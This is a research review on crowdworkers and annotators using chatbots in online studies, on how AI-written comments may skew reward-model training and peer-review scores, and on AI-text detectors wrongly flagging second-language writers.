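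Xu and Malkin also disabled copy and paste for another group on MTurk. This reduced AI use but did not make careless workers more careful. At least 27.5% of the group still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence so far on AI use in online studies in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, because they observed it directly. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those.

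The 1% covers every kind of study, including many that required little writing, so the rate for written comments could be much higher. Most of the workers also used other AI services, which the researchers did not observe. On the other hand, all 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, so they probably use it more than the average worker.

Workers also used AI for tasks other than writing. About 53% of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and 55% involved opinions, preferences or other personal responses. If annotators behave similarly, some preference labels may also come from a chatbot. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions. Where the instructions clearly prohibited AI, they paid for all 60 submissions that had a payment decision. Workers therefore had little financial reason to stop using AI.

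None of these studies observed the professional annotators who work for AI developers. Some of these annotators, like HelpSteer3's, are banned from using AI-written text and may be supervised more closely than Prolific workers. But they also write many similar comments in a row, which could make using a chatbot more tempting.

### What AI-written comments do to the data

AI assistance can hide differences in writing skill that a researcher might want to study, and in academic writing it already has to some extent. Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025), in *Bridging Language Barriers*, analysed more than a million abstracts and found that the vocabulary of native and non-native English speakers became similarly varied after ChatGPT's release. They inferred each author's language background from the origin of their name, which must have misclassified many people, but misclassification normally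 makes differences between groups harder to see. If annotators use the same tools, two pools could submit equally polished comments while differing greatly in how well they understood the responses.

AI-written text also differs in content. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI answers to one open question had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the others. They also resembled one another more. Such differences could alter the reward under RM-NLHF, which scores a model's critique by its overlap with a human comment. Suppose an annotator noticed one decisive fault, and a critique names only that fault. The critique has an F1 score of 1 against the annotator's own one-point comment. If a chatbot has expanded the comment to four points of equal weight, F1 falls to 2 × 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.4 and the critique loses its bonus. Training would then favour critiques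 that include the points the chatbot added.

Peer review is roughly similar to annotation, since it also combines a written judgement with a score. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 9,000 papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, each with one review that a detector classified as human and one it classified as AI-generated. Scores in the AI-generated reviews were one point higher on average, and the text put less emphasis on clarity and significance. Reviewers who delegate their work may differ from those who don't, but differences between papers can't explain the results because both sets of reviews covered the same papers. If annotators' comments changed in the same way, a reward model would learn less from them about clear writing and more about the chatbot's criteria.

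A model trained to imitate AI-written comments would learn its phrasing from another model. In a survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 12 of the 127 researchers who described the effects of AI text mentioned the risk of training future systems on it. Researchers have not yet measured what share of comments would have to be AI-written to noticeably change a reward model.

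### Detectors and false accusations

AI-text detectors have wrongly flagged the work of second-language writers. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. The detectors labelled more than half of these essays AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Many detectors use predictable wording as a sign of AI, and learners with a limited vocabulary write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

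Newer evidence shows that the problem depends heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, before and after professional editing. One of the researchers works for the company that did the editing. The table gives the share of manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 that each of five detectors wrongly classified as AI-generated.

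| Detector | Original | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Better English made one detector more likely to judge a manuscript AI-written and another less likely. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers, so it doesn't show whether these detectors treat them differently from non-native speakers. It also measured only how often the detectors flagged human writing as AI-written, and a detector can keep that rate low by rarely flagging anything.

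The bias may not extend to every language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) reports that essays by learners of Czech were less predictable on average than those by native speakers, so a detector that flags predictable text would not single out the learners in the same way.

Annotators' comments are particularly hard to classify because they are short. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that the detection company Turnitin responded to the 2023 findings by saying its own software had a significantly higher error rate for non-native writers only on texts under 300 words, its recommended minimum. HelpSteer3 limited comments to 250 words, so Turnitin's defence would not cover even the longest of them.

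Writers who edit their text with AI are more likely to be accused of having AI write it, even when the ideas are their own. Du and Koga discuss an experiment in which a detector classified 97 to 100% of scientific letters as human-written, then flagged 75 to 85% of them as AI-generated after ChatGPT had polished the prose. A developer who requires flawless English and also runs a detector may therefore penalize second-language annotators who use AI to meet that requirement.

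The share of accusations that are false also depends on how common AI use is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written comments and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If 30% of 10,000 comments are AI-written, it flags 2,700 correctly and 350 wrongly. If only 1% are AI-written, it flags 90 correctly and 495 wrongly, so about 85% of the accusations are false.

Human judgement of whether text is AI-written has similar risks. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers, and 44 had noticed AI use. Of these, 28 had relied on an AI-like writing style and 19 on answers that seemed too fluent or generic. An annotator who learned formal English at school could easily write this way without AI. Seventeen of the researchers rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers.

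Records of how someone produced a text are better evidence than its style, but they can also mislead. For example, Xu and Malkin's method would flag an annotator who copied a response into a translation program, drafted a comment in their first language and pasted in the English version. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that AI use can show in patterns across all of a person's answers as well as in single answers. Sehgal and colleagues also recommend assessing workers across studies, since a few people account for most of the AI use.

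Nine of the 44 researchers learned that workers had used AI because the workers told them without being asked. A developer could encourage this disclosure by openly allowing annotators to correct their text with AI and storing each draft alongside the corrected version. Reviewers would get readable comments, and researchers could still see what the model had changed.
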